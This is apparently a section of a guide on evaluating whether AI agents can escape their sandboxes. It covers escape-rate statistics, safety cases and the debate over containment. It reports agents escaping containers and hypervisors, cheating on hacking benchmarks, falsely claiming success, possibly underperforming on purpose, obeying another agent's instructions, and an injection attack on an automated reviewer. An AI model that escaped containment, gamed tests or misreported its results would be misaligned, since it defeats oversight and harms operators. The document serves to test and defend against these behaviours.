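kvmCTF's rewards would be unreliable weights for combining the stages into one score. On the current scale, writing anywhere in memory would count as 40% of an escape and a crash as 8%. Under the 2023 plan, a crash would have counted as 15%. Google roughly halved that relative value within nine months, but there is no reason to think that crashes had become half as likely to lead to escapes.

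Like contest prizes, these rewards depend on what the sponsor wants to see. Crashing a host earns twice as much as a limited read of its memory, although the read may be more useful to someone trying to escape. Apple warns that its rewards change with its security and privacy goals. An evaluator also cannot add the rewards together. Arghire in SecurityWeek quotes Google as saying it would not pay separate rewards for an escape and the memory write that enabled it.

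Some AI tests use dollars as their score. Xiao, Killian and colleagues valued the attacks that three models developed against smart contracts at $4.6 million in total, counting only contracts that people had exploited after the models' training data ended. This is a reasonable measure of what is at stake, but an easy attack can outscore a difficult one just because the contract holds more money. Engineers can estimate the chance that a near miss becomes an escape by counting how many trials that reached one stage went on to the next. Those rates apply only to the model and boundary they tested.

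### Measures for repeated trials

*Success per trial* is the number of escapes divided by the number of trials. *Success in at least one of k trials* is the chance that an attacker escapes at least once in *k* tries. If trials are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 10%, the chance of at least one escape in ten trials is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

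The formula assumes that trials are independent. Models A and B both average 20%, so it gives each an 89% chance of at least one success in ten trials. That is about right for Model B but far too high for Model A, which would keep solving the same eight tasks. The engineers should calculate the figure for each task separately and then average the results. If *c* of *n* trials on a task succeeded, the chance that *k* of those trials, picked at random, include a success is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* trials from *n*. For *k* = 3, this gives an average of 53% for Model B and 20% for Model A.

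*Cost to first escape* is the total tokens or money spent on trials through the first success. If each trial costs $10 and has a 10% chance of success, the average is $100, but about one attacker in 20 would need more than $280. If no trial succeeds, the cost should be recorded as "more than" the amount spent. *Furthest stage reached* is most useful when there are few escapes or none. One lucky trial can determine the result, so the engineers should also report how many trials got that far.

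These measures can rank models differently. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) ranks models on 100 private challenges, each with four steps that the agent must prove. BB Arena's operator also sells such challenges for training. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 22 solved. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 21 but had the most first-attempt solutions, 17. Hy4 Flash solved only nine, but at the lowest cost, $1.24 each.

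An outsider who practises on a spare copy of the payroll company's boundary can retry without anyone noticing. For that attacker, the engineers should measure cost to first escape and success in at least one of *k* trials, where *k* is the number of trials the attacker has the money and time to run.

In a monitored deployment, success per trial is the better starting point because a failed attempt may be the agent's last. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and a monitor catches half of all failed attempts and shuts the agent out for good. The agent's chance of ever escaping is 0.1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.5), or 18%, compared with 65% for ten unmonitored tries. This assumes that an alarm stops every copy of the agent. If it stops only one, the other 19 copies working that night can keep trying, and the risk is closer to that of the unmonitored case.

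None of these measures shows whether an exploit works reliably once an agent has written it. kernelCTF pays its reliability bonus only for exploits that steal the flag in at least 90% of runs. On a target with randomised memory defences, Google accepts only exploits that work at least 70% of the time, which excludes those that succeed by luck. For its V8 contest, Google asked for 80% success and a running time under five minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Bug Bounty Program Expands to Chrome V8, Google Cloud*. An agent might find an exploit in only one trial out of ten, but that exploit might then work nine times out of ten, and anyone who gets a copy can skip the search. The engineers should therefore save each successful exploit and rerun it about 20 times on fresh copies of the test machine.

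### Rulings on hard cases

Evaluators should settle these cases before the first trial, since a ruling made afterwards is easy to bend towards a preferred result.

**A crashed sandbox.** Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and end the agent's access. That is right for an escape rate, but a crash also cuts the trial short. In SandboxEscapeBench, crashes typically came 11% of the way through the agent's transcript and accounted for 20 of Claude Opus 4.6's 31 failures. The engineers should count the crash as a failure, then repeat the trial on a fresh machine and report the repeat separately. If the agent crashes the host or another copy's machine, it has affected something outside its boundary, which contradicts the payroll company's claim and needs its own entry, even though the agent gained no access. A host crash may also be an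 early warning, since a flaw that causes one can sometimes allow an escape, as Januscape did.

An escape by **an unintended route**, like the shortcuts in SandboxEscapeBench, is a true escape but doesn't measure the intended skill. The score sheet therefore needs one count for escapes by any route and another for escapes through the planted weakness. The difference can be large. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 records of 22 models on a hacking benchmark and found cheating in 37.1% of passes under the ordinary prompt. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%.

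Some of those models read flag files from the test's own infrastructure, which could be a real escape in an escape test. Others looked up published solutions online. If the rules allowed internet access, finding a flag that way crosses no boundary and the trial is invalid. A stricter prompt cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the prompt for an escape test shouldn't forbid unintended routes within the test's scope, because finding them is part of the test's purpose.

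If an agent gets out through a known flaw when the evaluator expected a new one, it has still escaped, provided the test machine matches the deployed one, because an attacker doesn't care how old a flaw is. But the escape isn't evidence that the agent can find new flaws. Google's *Expanding our exploit reward program to Chrome and Cloud* (2023) promised rewards for both known and new flaws in KVM, but when kvmCTF opened in 2024 it paid only for zero-days. kernelCTF accepts both kinds. Evaluators could sensibly copy its test for a new flaw, which is that the main Linux code has no fix and nobody has disclosed the flaw in any form.

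An escape that monitoring would have caught still counts as an escape if the agent reached a forbidden item, however quickly an alarm would have followed. The engineers should record the time between the escape and the alarm, and what the agent reached in between. They can record an attempt as blocked by monitoring only if the monitor was running during the trial and stopped the agent before it reached a forbidden item.

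A refusal counts as a trial without an escape when the test measures the product as deployed, but it is closer to missing data when the test measures the model's ability. Engineers should report the success rate both with and without refused trials, because dropping them can inflate the score if the model refuses the hardest tasks. They should also classify each trial by what the agent did, not by wording that sounds like a refusal.

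Runs where the agent gives up need similar care. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) ran two open-weight models on ExploitBench. The agents stopped on their own with budget left in 96.7% and 92.7% of runs. In separate runs where software prompted them to continue, they achieved an average of about five of 16 capabilities, up from about three. They also achieved 10.6% and 13.7% of the capabilities they had earlier judged impossible. An agent's statement that a boundary can't be broken is therefore weak evidence that it can't.

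**A false claim of success** is a failure, but the number of such claims is worth recording because it shows how much to trust the agent's reports. Marchand and colleagues found false claims in 86.7% of the failed DeepSeek-R1 transcripts they examined and in none from GPT-5 or Opus 4.5. DeepSeek-R1 submitted an average of 21 wrong flags per trial, and once submitted 94. Long random flags keep an agent from succeeding by guessing. Apple likewise rejects flags that researchers obtain by brute force.

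### A sample score sheet

The model and all the results below are invented. Model C has gone through the payroll company's full test of 2,200 trials.

| Measure | 400 trials with planted weaknesses | 1,600 short trials on the patched boundary | 200 long trials on the patched boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escapes by any route | 112 (28%) | 0 | 0 |
| Escapes through the planted weakness | 92 (23%) | Not applicable | Not applicable |
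| Tasks with at least one escape in ten trials | 19 of 40 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Cost to first escape | Median of $14 on 19 tasks; more than $80 on the other 21 | More than $12,800 | More than $36,000 |
| Exploits that worked in at least 90% of reruns | 84 of 112 | None to test | None to test |
| Escapes with an alarm within five minutes | 61 of 112 | None to test | None to test |
| Furthest stage: triggered a weakness | Not recorded | 71 | 44 |
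| Furthest stage: limited reach across a layer | Not recorded | 22 | 16 |
| Furthest stage: took over the virtual machine around the container | Not recorded | 5 (0.3%) | 9 (4.5%) |
| Crashes of the agent's own sandbox | 24 | 14 | 17 |
| Crashes of the host | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Refusals | 16 | 64 | 8 |
| Stopped early for other reasons | 88 | 702 | 55 |
| False claims of success | 9 | 31 | 12 |

A pass/fail score would show no escapes by Model C across the patched boundary. The detailed results show that it took over the surrounding virtual machine in 14 trials, far more often when it had more time and tokens. It also crashed the host twice, and those crashes already contradict the engineers' claim. The engineers should trace and close these routes before deployment, then repeat the trials. The 702 short trials that ended early are also a problem, because the agent didn't use the full budget that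 the company would report.

A published result should include at least:

- the date, the exact model, its prompt, tools and safeguards, and the version of each part of the boundary
- the number of tasks, the trials and budget for each, and whether anything urged the agent to continue
- results for each task, with crashes, refusals, early stops and missing runs counted separately
- the route of every escape, and whether the flaw was already known
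- the furthest stage reached and the number of trials that got there
- how the testers confirmed each success, and whether a person read the records

The task-by-task results matter most if the report has room for little else, because readers can use them to check the overall figures.

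## What a result of no escapes shows

Suppose the payroll company's engineers close the routes that Model C found, repeat the 1,600 short trials on the patched boundary, and see no escapes. Their manager asks what this means for the 100,000 runs planned for the first year. The standard statistical answer is less reassuring than most people expect.

### The highest escape rate a clean test allows

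If the trials are independent and each has the same probability *p* of an escape, the chance of no escapes in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). With 30 or more trials, 3/*n* is a good approximation, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Trials without an escape | 95% upper limit | 3/*n* | Escapes this limit allows in 10,000 uses |
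|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% | 4,500 |
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 2,600 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% | 490 |
| 300 | 1% | 1% | 100 |
| 1,600 | 0.19% | 0.19% | 19 |

If the true escape rate were above the limit, a test this long would find no escapes less than one time in 20. This is not the same as a 95% chance that the true rate is below the limit.

SandboxEscapeBench runs each task five times. Five trials without an escape can't rule out an agent that escapes nearly half the time. Even 300 can't rule out a 1% escape rate, which would produce about 100 escapes in 10,000 uses. For the payroll company, 1,600 trials without an escape are compatible with as many as 187 escapes in the first year.

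A small test can easily miss a common problem. In AISI's incident of July 2026, agents took unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. At that rate, a test of ten runs would include no such actions 42.5% of the time.

That figure treats every run as equally likely to go wrong, which wasn't the case. Anthropic counted nine such runs among Mythos 5's 43, which leaves one among the other models' 79 if both organisations counted the same way. Ten runs of Mythos 5 would have had about a 10% chance of missing the problem, and ten runs of the other models an 88% chance. An evaluator who mixes models in one test should therefore calculate a limit for each model, even though each limit will be higher than the pooled one.

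### Why the formula flatters a test

Trials on one boundary aren't independent, because the boundary has the same undiscovered flaws each time. They also usually involve the same model, which may overlook the same thing every time. For most tasks in SandboxEscapeBench, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 succeeded in either all five trials or none.

Survey statisticians correct for this kind of overlap by dividing the number of trials, *n*, by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, where *r* is the correlation between any two trials. If *r* is 0.1, the company's 200 long trials count as about ten independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1.5% to 27%. The correction is rough, and the engineers can't estimate *r* from a test with no escapes, since every trial had the same result.

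The bigger danger comes after the test, when one agent's discovery can let every later agent escape. Suppose an agent has a one in 100,000 chance of discovering a way out in any run. A test of 2,000 runs would show no escapes 98% of the time. If agents can't pass on what they discover, the company should then expect one escape in 100,000 runs. But if the first agent to escape leaves a note that every later agent reads and uses, the expected number is about 37,000.

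OpenAI's agents shared their discoveries in much this way, through the package service. A discovery can also spread if somebody publishes the flaw or a developer trains the next model on a description of it. More trials would do little about this, but monitoring would help a lot. If the payroll company stopped all work within 274 runs of the first escape, or about one night's work, the expected number of escapes would fall below 175.

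### Testing for very high reliability

Engineers who wrote aircraft software faced a similar problem decades ago. A common target for flight controls was one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini showed that a clean record proves very little at that level. If someone starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for some number of hours without a failure, they should expect only an even chance that it will run that long again without failing.

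After 1,600 clean trials, the payroll company would have an even chance of completing its next 1,600 runs, about six nights' worth, without an escape. Its chance of completing all 100,000 without one would be 1.6%. These figures assume no prior opinion about the boundary, which may be too pessimistic if its makers have tested it too, but an operator who wants better odds needs evidence beyond the trials.

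In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that having several separately written programs check one another doesn't get around this problem. Engineers could multiply the programs' small failure rates to get a tiny one only if the failures were independent. Butler and Finelli argued that engineers can't just assume independence, and that testing for it also takes too long.

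Multiplying the escape rates of two layers of containment can understate the risk that an agent gets past both. If an agent gets past the container in one run out of 1,000 and past the hypervisor in one attempt out of 1,000, the product is one in a million. However, an agent skilled enough to write a kernel exploit is also more likely than most to break a hypervisor, so the runs that get past the first layer are the most likely to get past the second. The true rate could be much higher than one in a million. Demonstrating a rate that low directly would take about 3 million trials without an escape, which would cost $30 million at $10 per trial.

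Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies to software testing a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed. If many species turned up only once in a survey, there are probably others that didn't turn up at all. In software, the chance that the next test reveals something new is roughly the number of things seen exactly once divided by the number of tests. Suppose the company's 1,600 short trials triggered 20 different weaknesses, none of which led to an escape, and eight of them appeared in only one trial. The next trial would then have about a 0.5% chance of triggering a new weakness. This estimate is more useful than a count of zero escapes because it shows whether testers were still finding new weaknesses when the trials ended.

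The method assumes that every test samples from the same set of possibilities in the same way. An attacker who learns from each attempt breaks that assumption. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) studies a milder case, automated testing tools that use earlier results to choose their next inputs. Estimators that ignored this learning greatly underestimated the remaining risk. An agent with notes and source code adapts far more than those tools do, so the engineers should treat the 0.5% as a minimum.

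### Combining the test with the base rate

The upper limit doesn't take into account what the engineers knew before the test. A Bayesian calculation includes this knowledge by starting with a probability for each possible situation, then giving more weight to those that fit the result.

The record of human escapes suggests that a large hypervisor or kernel very probably has a flaw somewhere, so the engineers might put the chance of one at 90%. They don't know whether their agent could find and use it. Suppose they split that 90% into a 30% chance that the agent could, with a 1% success rate per long trial, and a 60% chance that the flaw is out of its reach at this budget. This split is invented, and another team could reasonably choose different numbers.

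If the flaw is within reach, the chance of 200 trials without an escape is 0.99^200, or 13.4%. In the other two situations a clean test is certain. The engineers multiply each starting probability by the chance of a clean test, which gives 0.1, 0.6 and 0.04, and divide each by the total of 0.74:

| Situation | Before the test | After 200 clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 10% | 13.5% |
| A flaw out of this agent's reach | 60% | 81.1% |
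| A flaw this agent would exploit in 1% of trials | 30% | 5.4% |

The engineers have learned a lot about their agent but almost nothing about the boundary, which still has an 86.5% chance of containing a flaw. The clean test therefore gives them little reason to expect the boundary to hold against a better model, which might be able to exploit that flaw.

The result also depends on the assumed 1% success rate per trial. If the agent would succeed in only one trial out of 10,000, the 200 clean trials would lower the probability that it can escape only from 30% to 29.6%.

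All of this assumes that the agent showed its full ability. Weak elicitation makes a clean test more likely even when the agent could escape, so the result carries less information. The next table shows the probability that the flaw is within the agent's reach, starting from the same 30%:

| Elicitation | After 200 clean trials | After 2,000 clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| The agent shows its full ability in every trial | 5.4% | Under 0.01% |
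| The agent gives up at once in half of the trials | 13.6% | Under 0.01% |
| There is a 50% chance that something hides its ability in every trial | 19.5% | 17.6% |

Engineers can make up for agents that give up at random by running more trials, but not for a fault that affects the whole test, such as a missing tool, a filter left on by mistake, or a model that deliberately underperforms. Even unlimited trials would leave the probability at 17.6%.

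Finding such faults takes time that evaluators often don't have. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that independent evaluators once had about five weeks to test a model before release, but now sometimes have only five days. The payroll company has no such deadline. Its planted tasks are the best check on elicitation. If the agent solves nearly all of them with the same prompt and tools, the 50% in the last row could fall to a few percent. It would fall less if the engineers suspected the model of underperforming on purpose, because a model could solve the planted tasks and still hold back when tested on the real boundary.

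### The clean results at SandboxEscapeBench's hardest levels

In the first round of SandboxEscapeBench, nine models made about 225 attempts at the five tasks in levels 4 and 5, and the paper's main account reports no escapes. The formula gives an upper limit of 1.3% on the pooled escape rate. Several stronger models came out within two months of the paper's publication, and one of them, Mythos Preview, escaped in 16 of 25 trials on the same tasks.

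The formula was valid for the nine models, at least if their trials were independent, but it didn't apply to any other model. The newer models also had a token budget 40 times as large, so it isn't clear how long the first result would have lasted if the budget alone had changed.

Marchand and colleagues warned that failure at one token limit proves little, but they were more confident about well-run containers. Edera's *Container Escape Benchmark* quotes the paper as saying that "correctly configured, up-to-date container runtimes remain appropriate isolation for current models". That advice covered only the models of the time, a limit whose importance many readers would have missed. The revised paper recommends that developers treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default.

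### Edera's report of no escapes

Edera sells a product that runs each container in its own small virtual machine, called a zone, on a hypervisor derived from Xen. It took the 18 scenarios in SandboxEscapeBench and reported "Zero Escapes". The details are more mixed:

| Outcome | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Blocked | 16 |
| Partly countered ("mitigated") | 1 |
| Attack worked | 1 |

Edera ran 14 of the scenarios on a live cluster and judged the other four from its product's design. In the attack that worked, the operator had shared the host's whole file system with the zone, so Edera's staff could read the host's password file and change its list of scheduled jobs. Edera excludes this attack from its headline because the operator chose the setting. Edera is right that the operator was at fault, but SandboxEscapeBench includes such mistakes on purpose, and they expose the host regardless of who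 is to blame.

The 16 blocked attacks are evidence that the design removes some familiar escape routes. Edera had given its test container nearly every dangerous setting at once. The product ignored a request to share the host's list of processes and would not start a container set to use the host's network. Attacks on runc failed because the product doesn't use runc.

But these were known exploits against weaknesses that researchers had planted in ordinary containers. Most had little chance of working on a product with a separate, newer kernel. For 16 or 18 failures, the formula would give an upper limit of around 15% to 17%, but it doesn't apply because the exploits aren't a random sample of what an agent might try. Edera also wrote that the expected escape rate for language models drops from about 50% to zero. The 50% comes from agents that searched for a way out on their own, and replaying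 old exploits can't show how often such agents would escape from Edera's product.

A second test came closer to answering that question. Edera gave Claude Opus 4.6 root access inside a zone and documentation of the product's architecture, and told it to read a flag on the host. Edera's staff answered the model's questions. The model worked for days, examined the channels between the zone and the hypervisor, and reported that none of its attempts had succeeded.

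This is one trial, so the formula's upper limit is 95%. Edera wrote that its boundary held "Not because the frontier model lacked capability", but Edera didn't plant a hypervisor flaw to check whether Opus 4.6 could exploit one. On SandboxEscapeBench, the same model failed every trial at level 4. The test is still better evidence than the 16 blocked exploits, because the agent could adapt its attacks to Edera's product.

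After Trail of Bits' agent escaped from a KVM virtual machine, Edera argued that its own design would give an agent much less to attack. Edera's *"Isolation" isn't a security property. It's a spectrum* explains that its zones have no emulated devices by default, and that the company needed only one part of QEMU, which it rewrote in Rust, a memory-safe language. So many past hypervisor escapes went through emulated devices that the history supports this choice. Edera also discloses that Trail of Bits had audited its product and found no high-priority problems. But a customer deciding in December 2026 should want to see the long test repeated with a much stronger model than Opus 4.6.

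### When a pass expires

A pass describes one agent, one budget and one set of software on one date. The engineers should write down in advance which changes will void it:

| Change | Why the old result no longer applies | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | It may have skills the old one lacked. | Run the planted tasks again, then the trials on the real boundary. |
| More tokens, time or parallel agents | Some attacks need more work than the old limit allowed. | Test at the new limit. |
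| New tools or access | The agent may get a new route or better help. | Update the written claim and test the added route. |
| New software or settings | An update can add a flaw as well as remove one. | Check the settings, then run a smaller set of trials. |
| A newly published flaw | The agent, or an outsider, may no longer have to discover anything. | Patch or pause immediately, without waiting for a test. |

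A new model is easier to notice than a change in access. Access tends to grow a little at a time, and each addition looks too small to justify another test. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. By May 2026, that level of access was routine and had made its developers more productive.

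Freezing the software to keep a passing result valid leaves published flaws unfixed, and they become more dangerous every week. After its agent exploited flaws that Debian 12 had left unfixed, Trail of Bits concluded that operators now need a distribution that updates rapidly. The payroll company should expect each passing result to stay valid only briefly and make repeat tests cheap enough to run often.

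The company can at least keep the agent within the tested budget. Trail of Bits recommends limiting how long agents can operate and giving each one a fresh environment. If the company enforces its eight-hour limit and erases everything after each session, an agent can't build up a week's work.

Even without any of these changes, a pass should have an end date, because outsiders' tools keep improving. The SandboxEscapeBench result lasted a few months at most, so three months would be a reasonable initial limit.

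### Inability arguments in safety cases

Developers increasingly use test results in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes several kinds of argument that a safety case can contain. In an inability argument, developers claim that the model couldn't cause the harm even if it tried. In a control argument, they claim that measures around the model would prevent the harm even if the model were capable of it.

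*Safety Case Template for Frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out a possible inability argument about hacking. The developer lists the ways the model could contribute to serious harm, then chooses proxy tasks to test the skills each one requires. If the model does badly enough on those tasks, the developer argues that it couldn't contribute to serious harm in those ways.

A result of no escapes is the strongest evidence that an agent can't escape when the test is easier than the real attack. An agent that can't use an exposed Docker daemon to escape, even with a hint and plenty of tokens, is very unlikely to find a new flaw in a hypervisor. Failure against a fully patched boundary is weaker evidence, because there may have been no usable flaw to find.

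The SandboxEscapeBench results mean developers can no longer argue that the best models can't escape a container that is badly configured or has a known weakness of the kinds the benchmark covers. Trail of Bits' result also makes it hard to defend the claim that the strongest models can't find new flaws in a particular hypervisor within a particular budget.

The payroll company's claim that its agent "cannot" reach the host must therefore rest mainly on control. The trials still help support that claim, but the engineers also need evidence that the firewall works, that someone responds to alarms, and that an agent that escaped would find little worth stealing. The weakness of a control argument is that it depends on staff and software continuing to do what they did during the test.

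### Whether sandboxing can be enough

Security specialists and AI safety researchers drew different lessons from the incidents of 2026. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, describes both positions and tries to judge between them.

The incidents show bad security engineering. People know how to build sandboxes that work, so AI companies should build them and give their security teams the authority to enforce their use. Willison (2026) quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who believed an open-weight model from 2025, with suitable hacking software around it, could have escaped OpenAI's sandbox in the same way. Ptacek thought people were surprised only because they assumed "OpenAI has sounder sandboxes".

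A sufficiently intelligent agent will eventually escape any sandbox, and useful agents need too much access to isolate completely. The only lasting solution is therefore to make models that don't try to exceed their permissions.

Green agrees with the security side that OpenAI seems to have had no security team with clear authority over its training and evaluation runs, so the incidents can't show whether good containment would have failed. But Green doubts that stronger containment would be enough, because agents need outside information to be useful. Green compares a sandbox to an impregnable prison whose front gate is open to visitors and packages all day. The walls still help because they force everything through the gate, but someone has to inspect what passes through.

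Agents produce far too much data for people to read, so another model has to inspect it. Green argues that this brings the alignment problem back, since the operator has to trust the inspecting model. Some evidence supports this concern. Green cites METR's analysts, who used GPT-5.6 Sol to review transcripts of the Hugging Face attack and noticed that the model "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent". Willison describes an attack by the researcher Johann Rehberger on auto mode, Claude Code's automatic reviewer. Rehberger said the attack worked 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

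Rehberger concluded that people should run unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access, which is closer to the security side's advice. A guard that makes mistakes can still be useful if the sandbox limits the damage from those mistakes.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) also take a middle position, though they are more hopeful about containment than Green. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and that extra money would probably do more good in control than in alignment. But they think control will keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest in research, turn it into usable tools and change their organisations so that staff use them.

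In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) writes "It won't work" and quotes Trail of Bits' finding that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too much attack surface. The Trail of Bits researcher called Firecracker, a purpose-built alternative, a substantially harder target, but thought the agent might have escaped from it with more time.

How much this dispute matters to an operator depends on what the agent needs. Green's open gate is a serious problem for a company training frontier models, whose thousands of researchers keep changing the tools and network access. The payroll company's agent needs only a compiler and some libraries, which the engineers can load in advance. The company can therefore keep its gate almost closed, and could rely on good containment much more than OpenAI could.

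Green's last argument, that models are often too willing to obey anyone whose text they read, is harder for the payroll company to avoid. During the Hugging Face attack, an agent had decided that taking part was "clearly unethical", but reversed that decision when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Green fears that instructions could spread the same way between personal assistants, through email and shared documents, while every assistant stays inside its sandbox. As of September 2026, Green knew of no such attack outside research but expected one eventually.

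The payroll company's agent has a simpler way to do harm without escaping, because the code it repairs is supposed to leave the sandbox. A customer's program could contain hidden instructions to add a back door. If the agent followed them, the customer would install the back door with the repaired code. All 2,200 escape trials could end without an escape and never test for this. The engineers need separate tests in which they hide such instructions in the code and check what the agent returns.
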